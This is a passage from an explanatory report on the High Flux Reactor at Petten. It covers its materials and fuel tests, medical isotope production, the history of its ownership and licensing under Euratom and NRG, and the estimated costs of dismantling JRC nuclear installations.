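| 2022 | 257 | 238 | Leak in a primary system, inside the concrete |
| 2023 | 256 | 238 | Leak in the pool's lining; slow replacement of heat exchanger plates |

The total was 991 days, or 95% of the plan, which is good for a reactor about sixty years old. NRG reported 11 events to the Dutch regulator during this period, all at level 0 on the international scale, which means they had no safety significance.

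### From a graphite brick to a safety case

Project Blackstone shows how a test at Petten works from beginning to end. The electricity company EDF commissioned it for Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors. The cores of these reactors consist of graphite bricks, each weighing about 150 kilograms, which slow the neutrons and form the channels for the fuel and control rods. Carbon dioxide carries the heat away.

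Radiation makes this graphite shrink at first and later grow again. The inner part of a brick starts growing while the outer part is still shrinking, and the stress can crack the brick. The carbon dioxide also reacts with the graphite under radiation, so the bricks lose weight and strength. *Graphite core ageing*, by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains that EDF cannot replace the bricks and must show the regulator that it understands their ageing well enough to run the reactors safely.

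EDF can drill samples out of its reactors, but these show only the ageing that has already happened. In Blackstone, NRG aged such samples further, ahead of the reactors they came from. Van Staveren (2019), in *Graphite Activities at NRG*, describes the steps:

1. EDF's samples, drilled from reactor cores, travelled to Petten, where staff cut them into small specimens in hot cells and measured them.
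2. Staff sealed the specimens in a capsule, lowered it into the core and connected it to its own gas supply.
3. After the irradiation, they took the capsule apart in the hot cells and measured the specimens again.

The capsule had to closely reproduce conditions in the British reactors, or the graphite might have aged differently. Radiation heats everything in the core, so engineers have to calculate in advance how hot each specimen will get. NRG did this from the actual dimensions of the specimens and capsule parts, then measured and adjusted the temperature while the reactor was running. The temperature generally stayed within 20°C of the 420°C target.

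A computer model of the core predicted the neutron dose. NRG checked the prediction with small monitors in the capsule, which become radioactive as neutrons strike them. To control the weight loss, staff fed in carbon dioxide, analysed the gas coming out, and adjusted the amounts of carbon monoxide, methane and ethane, which slow the reaction that causes the loss.

Small specimens are harder to measure reliably than the larger ones that standard methods are designed for. NRG therefore tested its methods on materials with known properties and compared its results with those of other laboratories.

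### How many years fit into one

The strong flux at Petten gave the graphite its neutron dose faster than a British reactor would have. According to NRG PALLAS's *BLACKSTONE Program*, the project accelerated the ageing of graphite by about 5 to 10 times. The High Flux Reactor ran for 257 full-power days in 2020, so a specimen that spent the whole year in such a capsule would have aged by

257 × 5 = 1,285 days, or 3.5 years

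at the slower rate, and

257 × 10 = 2,570 days, or 7 years

at the faster one. These are years of continuous running in a British reactor.

At these rates, new graphite would take 1,095 to 2,190 full-power days to age by 30 years. That is about four to nine calendar years at Petten, too slow to help reactors that were already old. Graphite that had spent 30 years in a reactor could reach the equivalent of 35 years after 183 to 365 full-power days, so EDF used samples from its own cores.

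### What the British regulator made of the data

Using old graphite saved time but made the results harder to interpret. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Assessment of EDF’s graphite materials properties model in NP/SC 7766 V10 SS1* (2020) examined this problem in EDF's safety case for restarting a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland. The reactor had been shut since early 2018, when an inspection revealed more cracks than expected.

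EDF's safety case relied on a model that predicts the graphite's size, strength and other properties from its dose, weight loss and temperature. The model had included Blackstone data since 2012, along with measurements from the British reactors and older experiments. EDF used these predictions to calculate how the bricks would crack and how the damaged core would behave, including in an earthquake.

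The regulator's assessor considered Blackstone useful but saw a problem with the history of its specimens. Before EDF drilled them out, the specimens had been inside bricks that squeezed or stretched them as the graphite changed size, and these forces were absent in the capsule at Petten. Nobody knew exactly how much the specimens had shrunk before they were drilled out, so EDF could use only their rate of change at Petten, which is the change in size divided by the additional dose.

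Independent advisers also criticised EDF's choice of data. A University of Manchester model predicted different changes in the graphite's size, and the assessor concluded that there was no unique way to predict these changes at doses higher than the Hunterston reactor had already received.

The regulator asked EDF to find out how much these uncertainties mattered. Changing the predicted gaps between the bricks raised no overriding concern for the period EDF had requested. The result was less reassuring when the calculation assumed the bricks were 20% weaker, which added about 200 failures at the keys and slots that hold them together. The assessor thought 20% was a generous allowance for error and accepted the model for this limited period. For later safety cases, EDF was to recalibrate the model with recent inspection data or show that this would make no difference. The decision on restarting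 the reactor depended on a wider assessment.

This is good evidence that a regulator used data from Petten and did so critically. NRG PALLAS goes further and links the Blackstone data to a combined 40 years of life extension for 14 reactors, an average of just under three years each. Those extensions also depended on inspections and other data, so the High Flux Reactor deserves only part of the credit. Britain had left Euratom by the time of the Hunterston assessment, so the regulator that benefited was outside the community that owned the reactor.

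### Graphite tests from 2020 to 2023

Blackstone's third phase used graphite from Heysham 2 and Torness, two of Britain's newer gas-cooled stations. When the phase began, Nuclear Engineering International reported that the project's partners intended the data for safety cases to extend the stations' lives. NRG finished the last irradiation in 2020 and the measurements in 2022. The Hunterston assessment recommended only that the regulator consider seeking independent advice on newer Blackstone data, so it does not show that a regulator has used these later results.

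Other customers had graphite tested for reactors that did not yet exist. Terrestrial Energy, which is developing a molten-salt reactor, had several grades irradiated for 12 cycles between 2020 and 2022. NRG irradiated one set of samples for the graphite supplier SIAMC at high temperature and another under load, to see how far the graphite would creep. Creep is slow deformation under a steady load, and it helps a graphite core by relieving some of the stress. The Commission's paper gives the dates of these tests but no measurements, perhaps because the data belonged to the customers. It does not mention any regulator using the results.

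### Two fuel-creep tests that failed

Creep also matters in nuclear fuel, because a pellet that deforms easily presses less hard on its cladding. Computer programs that predict fuel behaviour need the rate of creep under radiation as an input. Measuring a pellet before and after irradiation does not show how quickly it deformed at each temperature and load.

The JRC and NRG tried to measure creep while the reactor was running. The JRC made two sets of small fuel discs, one of uranium oxide and one of mixed uranium and plutonium oxide. Each set formed a stack that the rig could compress at up to 100 megapascals, about a thousand times atmospheric pressure. A sensor recorded the height of the stack. The planned average temperatures ranged from 481 to 1,130°C, and staff could reach the higher ones by moving the rig to a position in the core with more heating.

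The mixed-oxide test belonged to INSPYRE, a project to support the licensing of fuel for prototype reactors under the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme. The uranium test was outside that project but had the same design so that researchers could compare the two fuels directly.

Both irradiations began at the end of June 2020. The inner container of the uranium test failed in the first cycle. The mixed-oxide test ran for another four cycles. Its temperature then rose rapidly and the pressure in its outer container dropped, which indicated a leak between the two containers. The test no longer met its safety conditions, and staff ended it in May 2021.

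An independent team investigated but could not establish the cause with certainty. It suspected the alloy used to join the parts and the method of grinding the thin tubes, and recommended changes to design checks, testing and project management. The planned comparison could not be made, and there were no data that a regulator could have used to license fuel. The European Commission's shorter report, *Operation of the High Flux Reactor in the period 2020-2023* (2025), which went to the Council and the European Parliament, mentions two experiments on fuel creep but not that both failed.

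### Salt, nickel and aluminium

NRG, the JRC and Delft University of Technology are working together on molten-salt reactors, in which a hot liquid salt carries away the heat and may also contain the fuel. One of NRG's experiments, SAGA, did not use the core at all. Staff put sealed capsules of salt in the pool beside spent fuel from the reactor, whose gamma rays struck the salt at a rate of about 30 kilograys an hour. (A few grays over the whole body can kill a person.)

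Researchers wanted to find out whether stored salt waste would release fluorine, a corrosive and poisonous gas. It did, and the pressure rose more in the capsules with heavier salts, which absorb more energy. In 2021 they heated the capsules in an oven to see how fast the fluorine would recombine with the salt. A doctoral student at NRG and Delft analysed the results, which were then published. A second round began in December 2023, with ordinary sodium chloride added so that researchers could see whether it released chlorine.

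A molten-salt reactor also needs metal that can withstand the salt. Nickel alloys resist corrosion, but neutrons turn some of the nickel into other elements and produce helium, which can make the metal brittle. In the ENICKMA experiment, NRG irradiated 100 samples of alloys from France, the United States, China and the Czech Republic for nine cycles. By the end of 2022 it had pulled irradiated samples apart at room temperature and at 650°C to measure their strength. The Commission's paper does not report which alloy did best. Both experiments were early research, and no regulator was waiting for the results.

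The longest test of the period was of an aluminium alloy used for parts of the Jules Horowitz Reactor, another test reactor, which France's CEA is building at Cadarache. Samples of the alloy were in the core at Petten from January 2017 to December 2023, for a total of 1,764 full-power days. They went to France in April 2024 for further study.

The test was part of France's contribution to the High Flux Reactor's research programme. Its results are meant for the surveillance programme of the new Jules Horowitz Reactor, which will monitor how the metal ages once the reactor is running. According to Esteban Gran, the JRC expected in 2015 that the Jules Horowitz Reactor would be one of the replacements for Petten for irradiating fuel samples from Karlsruhe. The High Flux Reactor was still supplying data for the new reactor in 2024.

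### Fuel for American reactor developers

More of the recent customers are companies that need data for a first licence. Kairos Power, an American company developing a reactor cooled by molten salt, has worked with NRG since 2023. Staff irradiate its graphite in several stages, each representing part of the reactor's life, and measure it in the hot cells between stages, according to NRG PALLAS (2026). The first graphite campaign ended in 2025. In December 2026 NRG PALLAS announced more tests of graphite and the first tests of steel for the reactor vessel. The results are to be used in Kairos's licensing process with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

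NANO Nuclear Energy, another American company, wants to qualify the fuel for its KRONOS microreactor, which means collecting enough evidence to show a regulator that the fuel will behave as the safety case assumes. The fuel consists of TRISO particles embedded in silicon carbide. Each particle is less than a millimetre across and has several protective coatings. The test should show whether the coatings and the silicon carbide stay intact and hold back the fission products.

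NANO Nuclear Energy announced the campaign in November in *NANO Nuclear Advances KRONOS MMR Fuel Qualification Program* (2026). The operator has confirmed that it will do the work. Arjan Vreeling, who manages fuel and materials irradiations at NRG PALLAS, commented on the collaboration in World Nuclear News' *Fuel and materials for US SMR designs to be tested* (2026). NANO Nuclear has paid a fee to reserve space in the reactor. Qualification work should begin in the second half of 2027 and continue into 2030. It includes examining the fuel before irradiation, so the fuel may enter the reactor somewhat after the work begins.

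Before the announcement, USNC, which previously owned the design, had arranged to test this type of fuel at Petten in two stages, as described in World Nuclear News' *USNC fuel to be qualified in Dutch reactor*. The US regulator has approved the method for qualifying the fuel, which includes months or years of steady irradiation at Petten and separate tests lasting minutes to hours to find out when the fuel fails, according to the American Nuclear Society's *UIUC microreactor fuel qualification methodology gets safety approval*. But the campaign has not yet produced any data for the regulator to judge.

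The High Flux Reactor at Petten has already tested and qualified a similar fuel for HTR-PM, a Chinese high-temperature reactor, according to NRG PALLAS's *Fuel Irradiation*. That fuel also contains TRISO particles, but in pebbles of a different design, so NANO Nuclear cannot simply reuse the results.

### Isotopes from the same neutrons

The reactor's best-known product is molybdenum-99. Staff put small uranium targets near the fuel, where neutrons split some of the uranium atoms, and molybdenum-99 is one of the fragments. A processing plant extracts it and sends it to hospitals. Molybdenum-99 decays into technetium-99m, which doctors inject into patients so that a camera can show how the heart is working or whether cancer has spread to the bones. Technetium-99m is used in about 80% of diagnostic procedures in nuclear medicine.

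Hospitals cannot stockpile molybdenum-99, because half of it decays every 66 hours. After a week, or 168 hours, the share left is

(1/2)^(168/66) ≈ 0.17

A week's delay therefore destroys more than four-fifths of a shipment, and reactors have to keep producing it all the time.

The Commission puts the output at 30,000 patient doses a day, and at more than 40 million doses in the 991 days that the reactor ran from 2020 to 2023. These figures do not fit together:

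30,000 × 991 ≈ 29.7 million

The larger total is possible only if 30,000 is a daily average over all 1,461 calendar days, which gives about 43.8 million. The staff paper also says that 25,000 patients a day depend on the reactor's isotopes, while the shorter report says 30,000. The exact number is uncertain, but Petten is one of the world's largest producers of these isotopes by any of these estimates.

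Demand is also growing for isotopes that treat disease, especially lutetium-177. Doctors attach it to a molecule that binds to cancer cells, so its radiation damages them from close by. Clinical use grew after regulators approved a lutetium drug for prostate cancer in 2022, and NRG PALLAS invested in more production that year.

### Competition for space and time

Isotope targets and experiments can share the reactor during the same cycle, so the limit on running both is mainly space. Three facilities in the core and five at the poolside produce molybdenum-99. Two more in the core produce therapeutic isotopes, and a pneumatic tube carries samples in and out to make holmium-166. If each facility in the core takes up one position, isotopes occupy about 5 of the 17 positions.

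NRG PALLAS has a programme to expand isotope production from 2022 to 2026, mostly by using the existing process more efficiently. This should limit the loss of space for research. None of the experiments the Commission describes lost its place to isotope production, but a company that pays years ahead to reserve capacity presumably expects space to be scarce.

Isotope customers need deliveries every week, while a materials test needs the right total dose and can usually be delayed by a few weeks with little effect. Disruptions to the reactor's operation in 2012 and 2013 severely affected isotope production, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2016)170* (2016). The operator therefore has a strong reason to keep a regular schedule and avoid experiments that might interrupt it. The regular schedule also helps researchers plan long irradiations.

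The most urgent reason to keep the reactor open is its supply of medical isotopes. EDF could have coped with a late graphite result by running its reactors for shorter periods or shutting them down, at a cost, but hospitals would have to find another isotope supplier within days if the reactor stopped. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *How will the High Flux Reactor enter the third millennium?*, about 60% of nuclear medicine procedures in Europe seem to have used products from Petten around the turn of the century.

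Research alone would be a weaker argument for keeping the reactor open. From 2020 to 2023 the reactor ran a modest number of experiments, some valuable and two unsuccessful. Other test reactors could probably have taken on some of them. But closing the reactor would have interrupted tests that had already run for years, and moving them would have required designing new rigs and proving again that the conditions were right.

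In 2023 the Dutch government decided to pay the full cost of replacing the High Flux Reactor. The new reactor, PALLAS, is under construction at Petten and will take over isotope production and materials testing. Until it is ready, the High Flux Reactor has to keep running to supply hospitals with isotopes, which also gives companies such as Kairos and NANO Nuclear time to finish their tests.

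## Who owns, runs, licenses and pays for the High Flux Reactor

Euratom holds the High Flux Reactor on a 99-year lease, but the Dutch company NRG PALLAS operates it and answers to the regulator for its safety. The Netherlands provides almost all the money for the reactor's Euratom programme. This division of roles took more than forty years to develop, and the most contentious part was who should hold the licence.

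### A lease that counts as ownership

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) first states that the 1961 agreement with the Netherlands put the reactor "at the disposal of" Euratom. It later calls the Commission the owner, explaining that this means a 99-year lease.

*Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Europese Gemeenschap voor Atoomenergie* (1961), published in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, grants Euratom an *erfpacht*. This is a long lease, entered in the land register, that lets the holder use land and the buildings on it much as an owner would. People with a 99-year lease on an English flat have similar rights and usually call themselves its owners. Euratom received one lease on the reactor and its site and another on about 25 hectares for its own laboratories, each for one guilder a year. Most of the land still belonged to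 the Dutch state.

Euratom and the Netherlands planned to invest 18 million units of account in the Petten centre, 10 million from Euratom and 8 million from the Netherlands. The rent for the reactor was low, but the two sides valued the reactor at 7 million and counted it towards the Dutch share, so the Dutch government had to pay only 1 million more.

The Dutch government explained the deal to parliament in *Goedkeuring van de op 25 juli 1961 te Brussel gesloten Overeenkomst* (1961). It expected a shared reactor to be busier than a national one, which would make each irradiation cheaper. Reactor Centrum Nederland (RCN), which was building the reactor, gave it up without compensation, although Dutch industry and electricity companies had paid for part of it. The United States also had to consent, because the reactor and its fuel came from there. Dutch experiments would have priority for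 four years, after which the reactor would become an instrument of the Community.

The agreement made the Commission responsible for the reactor's running costs from the date of the transfer but has no clause on dismantling. The Dutch Treaty Database records no termination, so the lease should last until about 2061.

### A licence holder that did not run the reactor

RCN was responsible for operating the reactor during the four-year transition and protected the Commission against claims from third parties. The Commission decided which irradiations RCN should carry out, after a joint committee had proposed them. RCN then continued as operator under a contract of June 1967. It later became the Energy Research Centre of the Netherlands (ECN), and NRG eventually took over the work. By 2020 NRG was a partnership of two foundations, which ANVS's *Vergunning NRG te Petten in verband met de actualisatie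 van de voorschriften* (2020) names as Stichting NRG and Stichting ECN Nucleair. (ANVS is the Dutch nuclear regulator.)

The *Kernenergiewet-vergunning* (2005) of VROM, the Dutch environment ministry, sets out the history of the reactor's licence. RCN received the first operating licence on 17 October 1962, under a general law on nuisances. In 1968 the JRC became the owner of the reactor and therefore also the licence holder. Euratom's takeover is usually dated six years earlier. The site agreement allowed Euratom to use the reactor before the lease was registered, which may explain the gap.

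From 1968, Dutch ministers licensed a department of the Commission. This was legally awkward because Euratom's premises were inviolable, so national officials had no automatic right to enter. Under the site agreement, the Commission had to admit Dutch inspectors whenever this could reasonably be expected of it, and Community officials could accompany them. The arrangement seems to have worked well enough for routine licensing. The authorities issued about 15 amendments to the licence, including one in 1983 for a new reactor vessel.

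But the JRC was now legally responsible for the safety of a reactor that another organisation ran. When the KFD, the nuclear inspectorate that preceded ANVS, became concerned about NRG around the end of 2001, it had to act through the JRC. A minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that communication between NRG's managers and its reactor operators was not open enough. The KFD required the JRC to have independent experts examine NRG's quality management and safety culture.

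### The dispute over a weld in 2002

The new reactor vessel had a flaw in one of its welds. In a press statement, the Joint Research Centre (2002) called it a "known crack (in fact an internal welding anomaly)" that had existed since the vessel was installed in 1984.

In early February 2002, the Dutch environment minister, Jan Pronk, called for stricter safety measures. CORDIS's *JRC reactor to be shut down following expansion of crack* (2002) reported that the crack was growing and that Pronk had accused JRC staff of running the reactor without an emergency cooling system. The JRC insisted that the reactor was safe but recommended shutting it down to measure the weld again. It also pointed out that NRG operated the reactor, although the JRC was still responsible as licence holder.

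The JRC first suggested closing the reactor within days. It then agreed with the KFD to finish the operating cycle on 18 February, so as to disrupt the supply of medical isotopes as little as possible. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Pronk had ordered the closure, but the JRC described it as its own decision.

Two groups of outside experts then examined the reactor. CORDIS's *JRC high flux reactor restarted* reports that Serco Assurance, a British company, found no evidence that the weld defects had grown since the previous inspection. Serco accepted that the reactor could restart and run until the next inspection, in the summer of 2003, and saw no reason in principle why it could not run until 2015.

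An International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) team was more critical of the management. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a website on the history of Dutch nuclear power, the team found that people sometimes put production before safety and that not everyone understood the responsibility for safety equally well. It also doubted the independence of the internal committee that reviewed reactor safety. The reactor received permission to restart on 22 March. The concerns about the organisation were justified, although the fear of a growing crack had little basis.

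Another alarm followed in September, when a professor from Utrecht suggested on television that the reactor could explode like an atomic bomb. A panel of experts, including the professor, concluded that it could not. The programme also raised the more realistic possibility that a complete break in the main cooling pipe might melt the core. Analysts found that a break in the worst place could do this, but they expected such an accident only about once in ten million years. The operators would have had a few minutes to open two valves. An extra device on the reactor vessel, planned for installation in autumn 2003, would give them more than an hour.

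### Why the licence passed to NRG in 2005

In 2003 the JRC told the Dutch government that it wanted to transfer the reactor's licence to NRG but remain the owner. Its reasons included bad publicity and its lack of direct influence over how the reactor was run, according to the environment ministry's letter to parliament, *Opwerking van radioactief materiaal* (VROM, 2003). The IAEA had suggested the same change after its visit.

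The government refused to transfer the existing licence because it was out of date. The JRC and NRG therefore applied together for a new one in December 2003. Their application also covered a switch from uranium enriched to at least 89%, which could be used in nuclear weapons, to uranium enriched to 20% or less. The reactor first ran on the new fuel alone in May 2006, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Petten research reactor converts to using low-enriched fuel*.

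The ministers approved the application on 7 January 2005. They explained that the old arrangement could cause confusion about who was responsible for running the reactor safely, so the organisation that ran it should hold the licence. Before agreeing, they reviewed an analysis of NRG's organisation against IAEA standards and accepted a schedule for correcting its weaknesses. NRG became the licence holder on 18 February, according to the inspectorate's report, KFD (2004).

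The new licence did not fully separate NRG's responsibilities from the JRC's. The JRC had accepted the eventual cost of dismantling the reactor, but the ministers could impose the legal duties only on the licence holder, NRG. They left NRG to reach a watertight agreement with the JRC. NRG also had to notify the ministry at least three months before changing its operating contract with the JRC, so the Dutch authorities could follow the relationship between owner and operator.

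### Repairs and outages under the new licence holder

The first big test of the new arrangement concerned the pipes that carry cooling water out of the reactor. Inspections in 2005 had revealed four places where these pipes bulged inwards and their walls had thinned, according to the inspectorate's review, KFD (2009). In January 2009 NRG asked for permission to depart from the licence so that it could restart the reactor before repairing the pipes.

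The KFD assessed the request, and the Dutch government asked the IAEA to review the KFD's work. The IAEA's international team recommended that, after the temporary restart, the reactor not run beyond 1 March 2010 and that NRG shut it down immediately if the pipes leaked (IAEA, 2009). NRG also had to check the leak monitoring system rigorously during the year.

The reactor was then out of service for repairs to the lining around the plug at the bottom of its vessel. It restarted on 9 September 2010, once the cooling system again met the licence terms, according to VROM's *Opwerking van radioactief materiaal* (2010). NRG had made the request and the Dutch authorities had decided on it, although Euratom owned the reactor. The Commission had already ruled out paying for repairs from its own budget, so the money had to come from NRG, its customers or the governments that supported the reactor.

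A longer series of problems began in November 2012. The European Commission's *Operation of the High Flux Reactor in the period 2012-2013* (2016) describes two leaks. An underground pipe had leaked tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, into the groundwater, and water from the main cooling circuit was escaping into the reactor pool. As licence holder, NRG was responsible for the repair. The economics minister kept parliament informed, for example in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Opwerking van radioactief materiaal* (2013).

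In February 2013 NRG reported that its safety analysis had omitted the possibility of a break in a drain pipe connected to the reactor vessel. According to the Laka Foundation's *Deficiency in the safety evaluation of the primary reactor drain line*, such a break could have let water drain away uncontrollably, and fuel damage within 30 minutes could not be ruled out. This was a level 2 event on the international scale, more serious than any that NRG reported from 2020 to 2023. The reactor was already shut down when NRG found the problem.

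Later in 2013 NRG put all its nuclear facilities on standby while it improved its technology, procedures and organisation. The reactor ran for 81 of the 166 days planned that year. The KFD authorised its return to service in early 2014.

The Dutch state lent €82 million in October 2014 to help keep the reactor running, according to *Hoge Flux Reactor te Petten*, a critical history (Damveld, 2014). That same month, the economics minister emphasised that NRG had primary responsibility for safety (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Opwerking van radioactief materiaal*, 2014). Whistleblowers raised further concerns in 2016, and the regulator invited the IAEA to examine NRG's safety culture.

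The 2023 leak in the pool lining was much less serious, though it delayed the reactor's return to service. NRG reported it to ANVS and submitted a safety assessment. Small amounts of water had seeped through the aluminium lining since the reactor first started, and the design allowed for this by collecting the water in drainpipes, so a leak there is not necessarily dangerous.

In October 2024 the reactor failed to restart after routine maintenance because a pipe above the vessel had become deformed. NRG PALLAS decided to repair the pipe first, and the regulator monitored the work (ANVS, *High Flux Reactor at Petten temporarily shut down*, 2024).

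Transferring the licence made responsibility easier to trace, although it did not prevent further technical or organisational problems. In 2002 the JRC had to answer for an operator it did not control, whereas in 2013 the organisation that found the gap in the safety analysis could also stop the reactor and fix the gap.

### How the supplementary programmes work

The Council still has to adopt each of the reactor's supplementary programmes, even though only the participating countries pay.

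For the current programme, NRG pays on behalf of the Netherlands, and the CEA pays on behalf of France. Their contributions enter the EU's general budget as assigned revenue, so the Commission can spend the money only on this programme. The JRC manages the programme and pays some of the money to the reactor's operator, which is also NRG.

The contributions have changed over time:

| Period | Netherlands | France | Belgium | Total | Dutch share |
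|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | €14.5 million | €0.6 million | €0.6 million | €15.7 million | 92% |
| 2020–2023 | €26.654 million | €1.2 million | None | €27.854 million | 96% |
| 2024–2027 | €26.215 million | €0.6 million | None | €26.815 million | 98% |

The first row covers two years and the others four, so the yearly average fell from €7.85 million to about €6.7 million, even before inflation. France halved its contribution between the last two programmes.

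The money covers more than running the reactor. According to the European Commission's report on 2020 to 2023, the JRC spent €5.7 million on managing spent fuel, €2.6 million on utilities and support such as legal advice, and €281,000 on its own staff. Another €3.2 million went into a fund for dismantling the reactor. These items total about €11.8 million, leaving €16 million, or €4 million a year, for the operator and any other costs. The reactor also needs commercial income, mainly from isotopes, to balance its budget.

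The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (Euratom) 2020/960* (2020) specifies that the contributions are fixed, even if operation, maintenance or dismantling costs more than expected. The contributing governments therefore know how much they will pay, but someone else has to pay for a large repair.

The Commission interprets a declaration it made at a Council meeting on 27 June 1996 to mean that its institutional budget will not cover the reactor's operating costs, including maintenance and repairs. In the declaration, it agreed that the reactor could contribute to Community research if the reactor had adequate funding. The JRC's institutes could buy irradiations, and the reactor could compete for work in Community programmes.

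This is a considerable change from 1961, when the Commission agreed to bear the running costs. Formally, it still pays some of them, because the supplementary programme is part of the EU budget. But the money comes from the Netherlands and France, and the Commission does not cover any deficit.

### Programmes adopted after they began

The programme for 2020 to 2023 expired before the Council had adopted a successor. The JRC's Board of Governors gave its opinion on the next programme in November 2024, and the Commission proposed it in March 2025. The Council adopted it on 22 May, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)111* (2025). By then almost 17 months of the four-year programme had passed, so the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the adoption of the 2024-2027 high flux reactor* (2025) applied retroactively from 1 January 2024.

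Such delays are normal. The Council adopted the programme for 2012 to 2015 in November 2012, the one for 2016 to 2019 in May 2017 and the one for 2020 to 2023 in June 2020, so the reactor began each period without an adopted programme. It could keep running because NRG held the licence, employed the operators and sold isotopes. A laboratory that depended entirely on the Council would have had much more trouble, as Ispra did while it waited for a decision on Super-SARA.

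### What Euratom controls in practice

As owner, Euratom has some influence through its contract with the operator and the work programme agreed by the Commission and the contributing countries. The JRC reports to the Council and Parliament on how well the reactor has run and how the money has been spent. It can also ask for outside scrutiny. In early 2005, as the licence was changing hands, the IAEA carried out a full safety review at the JRC's request, according to the JRC's *Operation and utilisation of the high flux reactor*.

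Judging by its staff costs, the JRC now does little of the work. It charged the programme €281,000 for staff over four years, or about €70,000 a year, which is hardly enough to employ one senior engineer. Managing the programme is evidently a small job, though other JRC staff do research with the reactor.

Organisations other than Euratom make important decisions about the reactor. NRG PALLAS decides when to stop it for repairs and is responsible for the isotope business. ANVS enforces the licence conditions. Even the final shutdown seems to be the operator's decision, since the Council's decision provides for the Dutch and French payments to stop if NRG notifies the regulator that it is closing the reactor permanently. As owner, Euratom could presumably end its contract with NRG, but it would then need another organisation that the Dutch authorities accepted as licence holder.

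In the 1960s the Commission decided which irradiations to carry out and paid for the reactor from common funds. Today it is mainly an owner that has another organisation run the reactor on its behalf, though it must also pay for decommissioning. This makes sense for safety, because the organisation that answers to the regulator also employs the control room staff. But Euratom has little say over what is tested in the reactor unless the JRC pays for an experiment or finds partners who will.

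### PALLAS, a Dutch replacement

The Dutch state is funding construction of the new reactor, PALLAS, without a supplementary Euratom programme, rather than repeating the 1961 arrangement. NRG PALLAS holds both the construction licence and the licence for the High Flux Reactor, according to the official gazette, Staatscourant (2025). The Dutch parliament supervises PALLAS as a "major project". The health minister is in charge of it, which reflects the importance of isotopes.

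In June 2026 the Dutch health ministry confirmed that the High Flux Reactor would close once its replacement, PALLAS, which was still unfinished, was ready (Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport, *Pallas-reactorproject*, 2026). In 2014 the government wanted the High Flux Reactor to run until 2023, but its current research programme lasts until the end of 2027, and NANO Nuclear's planned fuel tests would continue into 2030.

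The Netherlands already provides 98% of the money for the High Flux Reactor's programme, so national ownership of the new reactor is a smaller step than it might appear. A nationally owned reactor can still serve foreign customers, just as the High Flux Reactor serves American companies. Euratom will keep its lease on the old reactor, which the Dutch government expects the JRC to dismantle.

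## The cost of dismantling the reactors at Ispra and Petten

Euratom has to pay for dismantling its nuclear installations after they close. In its accounts for 2025, the European Union estimates that the remaining work at the four JRC sites will cost €1,880 million. Most of the work so far has been at Ispra, where all the reactors shut down decades ago. The High Flux Reactor at Petten is still running, and the fund for dismantling it holds only about a tenth of the money needed.

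### What an owner owes after shutdown

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (Euratom) 2021/100* (2021) defines decommissioning as the measures that allow a regulator to lift some or all of its controls from a nuclear facility. A research reactor involves four main jobs:

1. **Removing the fuel.** The fuel has to cool first. The European Commission's *Decommissioning of Nuclear Installations and Management of Radioactive Waste* (2013) expects cooling and removal at Petten to take about three and a half years.
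2. **Treating the old waste.** Staff measure how radioactive it is, pack it, often in concrete, and send it to a store.
3. **Dismantling the reactor.** Workers cut up the equipment and clean the buildings, which creates more waste.
4. **Releasing the site.** The regulator lifts its controls once the remaining radioactivity is low enough.

The owner can then reuse the buildings, or demolish them and restore the land, which the Commission calls the "green field" option. The European Commission's *Decommissioning of nuclear installations and waste management* (2004) explains that the Commission budgeted for this option because others own the land under its installations. Demolition added about €76 million, or 7%, to the estimate at the time.

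Until dismantling begins, the owner has to guard, maintain and monitor the closed buildings. The Commission estimated in 2013 that every further year of delay at Ispra would cost €5 million to €7 million.

### ESSOR, closed but left standing

When the Council cancelled the Super-SARA tests in 1983, the European Commission had already estimated that dismantling the ESSOR reactor completely would cost 46.5 million ECU, a third of which was a margin for error. The work would have taken four years, after which the JRC could have reused most of the buildings without radiation protection.

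The reversible shutdown that the Commission preferred would take only two years. Staff would unload and seal the core, remove the nuclear material and heavy water, and keep the neighbouring radioactive laboratories in use. The Commission also hoped to keep a permit for other nuclear experiments in the building. This plan would free staff sooner but put off the hardest work. Thirty years later, the JRC had only started to write detailed dismantling plans for individual installations at Ispra. The Commission's later estimates cover whole sites, so they do not show whether 46.5 million ECU would have been enough for ESSOR.

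### How the estimates grew

The Commission launched a programme in 1999 to dismantle its obsolete installations without further delay. The JRC's expert advisers saw no benefit in waiting for the radioactivity to decay, as some owners do. Contamination is also more likely to spread as neglected buildings age.

The estimates since then do not all cover the same work:

| Year of estimate | All four sites | Ispra | Petten | Basis |
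|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | €453 million | Not given | Not given | Whole programme, 1998 prices |
| 2002 | €941 million | Not given | Not given | Whole programme, 2003 prices |
| 2003 | €1,145 million | €645 million | €69 million | Whole programme with demolition, 2003 prices |
| 2008 | €1,222 million | €676 million | €69 million | Whole programme, 2003 prices |
| 2012 | €989 million | €506 million | €73 million | Work from 2014 onwards, 2012 prices |
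| 2025 | €1,880 million | Not given | Not given | Work from 2026 onwards, with future inflation, discounted to present value |

The estimate more than doubled between 1998 and 2002, rising by €488 million. Inflation accounted for only €60 million of this. The largest increase was €122 million for final waste disposal, mostly because Italy's expected charges had risen. Another €101 million was for dismantling and the waste it produces, since the first estimate had relied on a preliminary inventory. The JRC had also left out €49 million of staff costs.

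The Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, helped to expose some of these gaps. It asked for an outside evaluation to support the figure in the accounts, and wanted the figure to include staff costs. The JRC had been paying its decommissioning staff from the research budget, so decommissioning competed with research projects for money.

Four organisations carried out the evaluation, and their estimate was 13.6% higher than the JRC's before demolition. They included NRG, which operated the High Flux Reactor, and the Karlsruhe research centre, which handled the JRC's waste at that site, so the group was not entirely independent of the JRC. Three experts who reviewed the programme in 2011 and 2012 found it broadly on track but warned that many of the figures included little or no allowance for uncertainty, especially for the years after 2020.

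The total in the EU's accounts rose from €1,796 million to €1,880 million during 2025. The JRC spent €53 million that year, but revised estimates, including a new one for Ispra, added €137 million. The figures for the other three sites still date from 2017, and according to the accounts, the total could increase significantly. The EU has not saved this money and will have to find it in future budgets.

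### Why Ispra is taking so long

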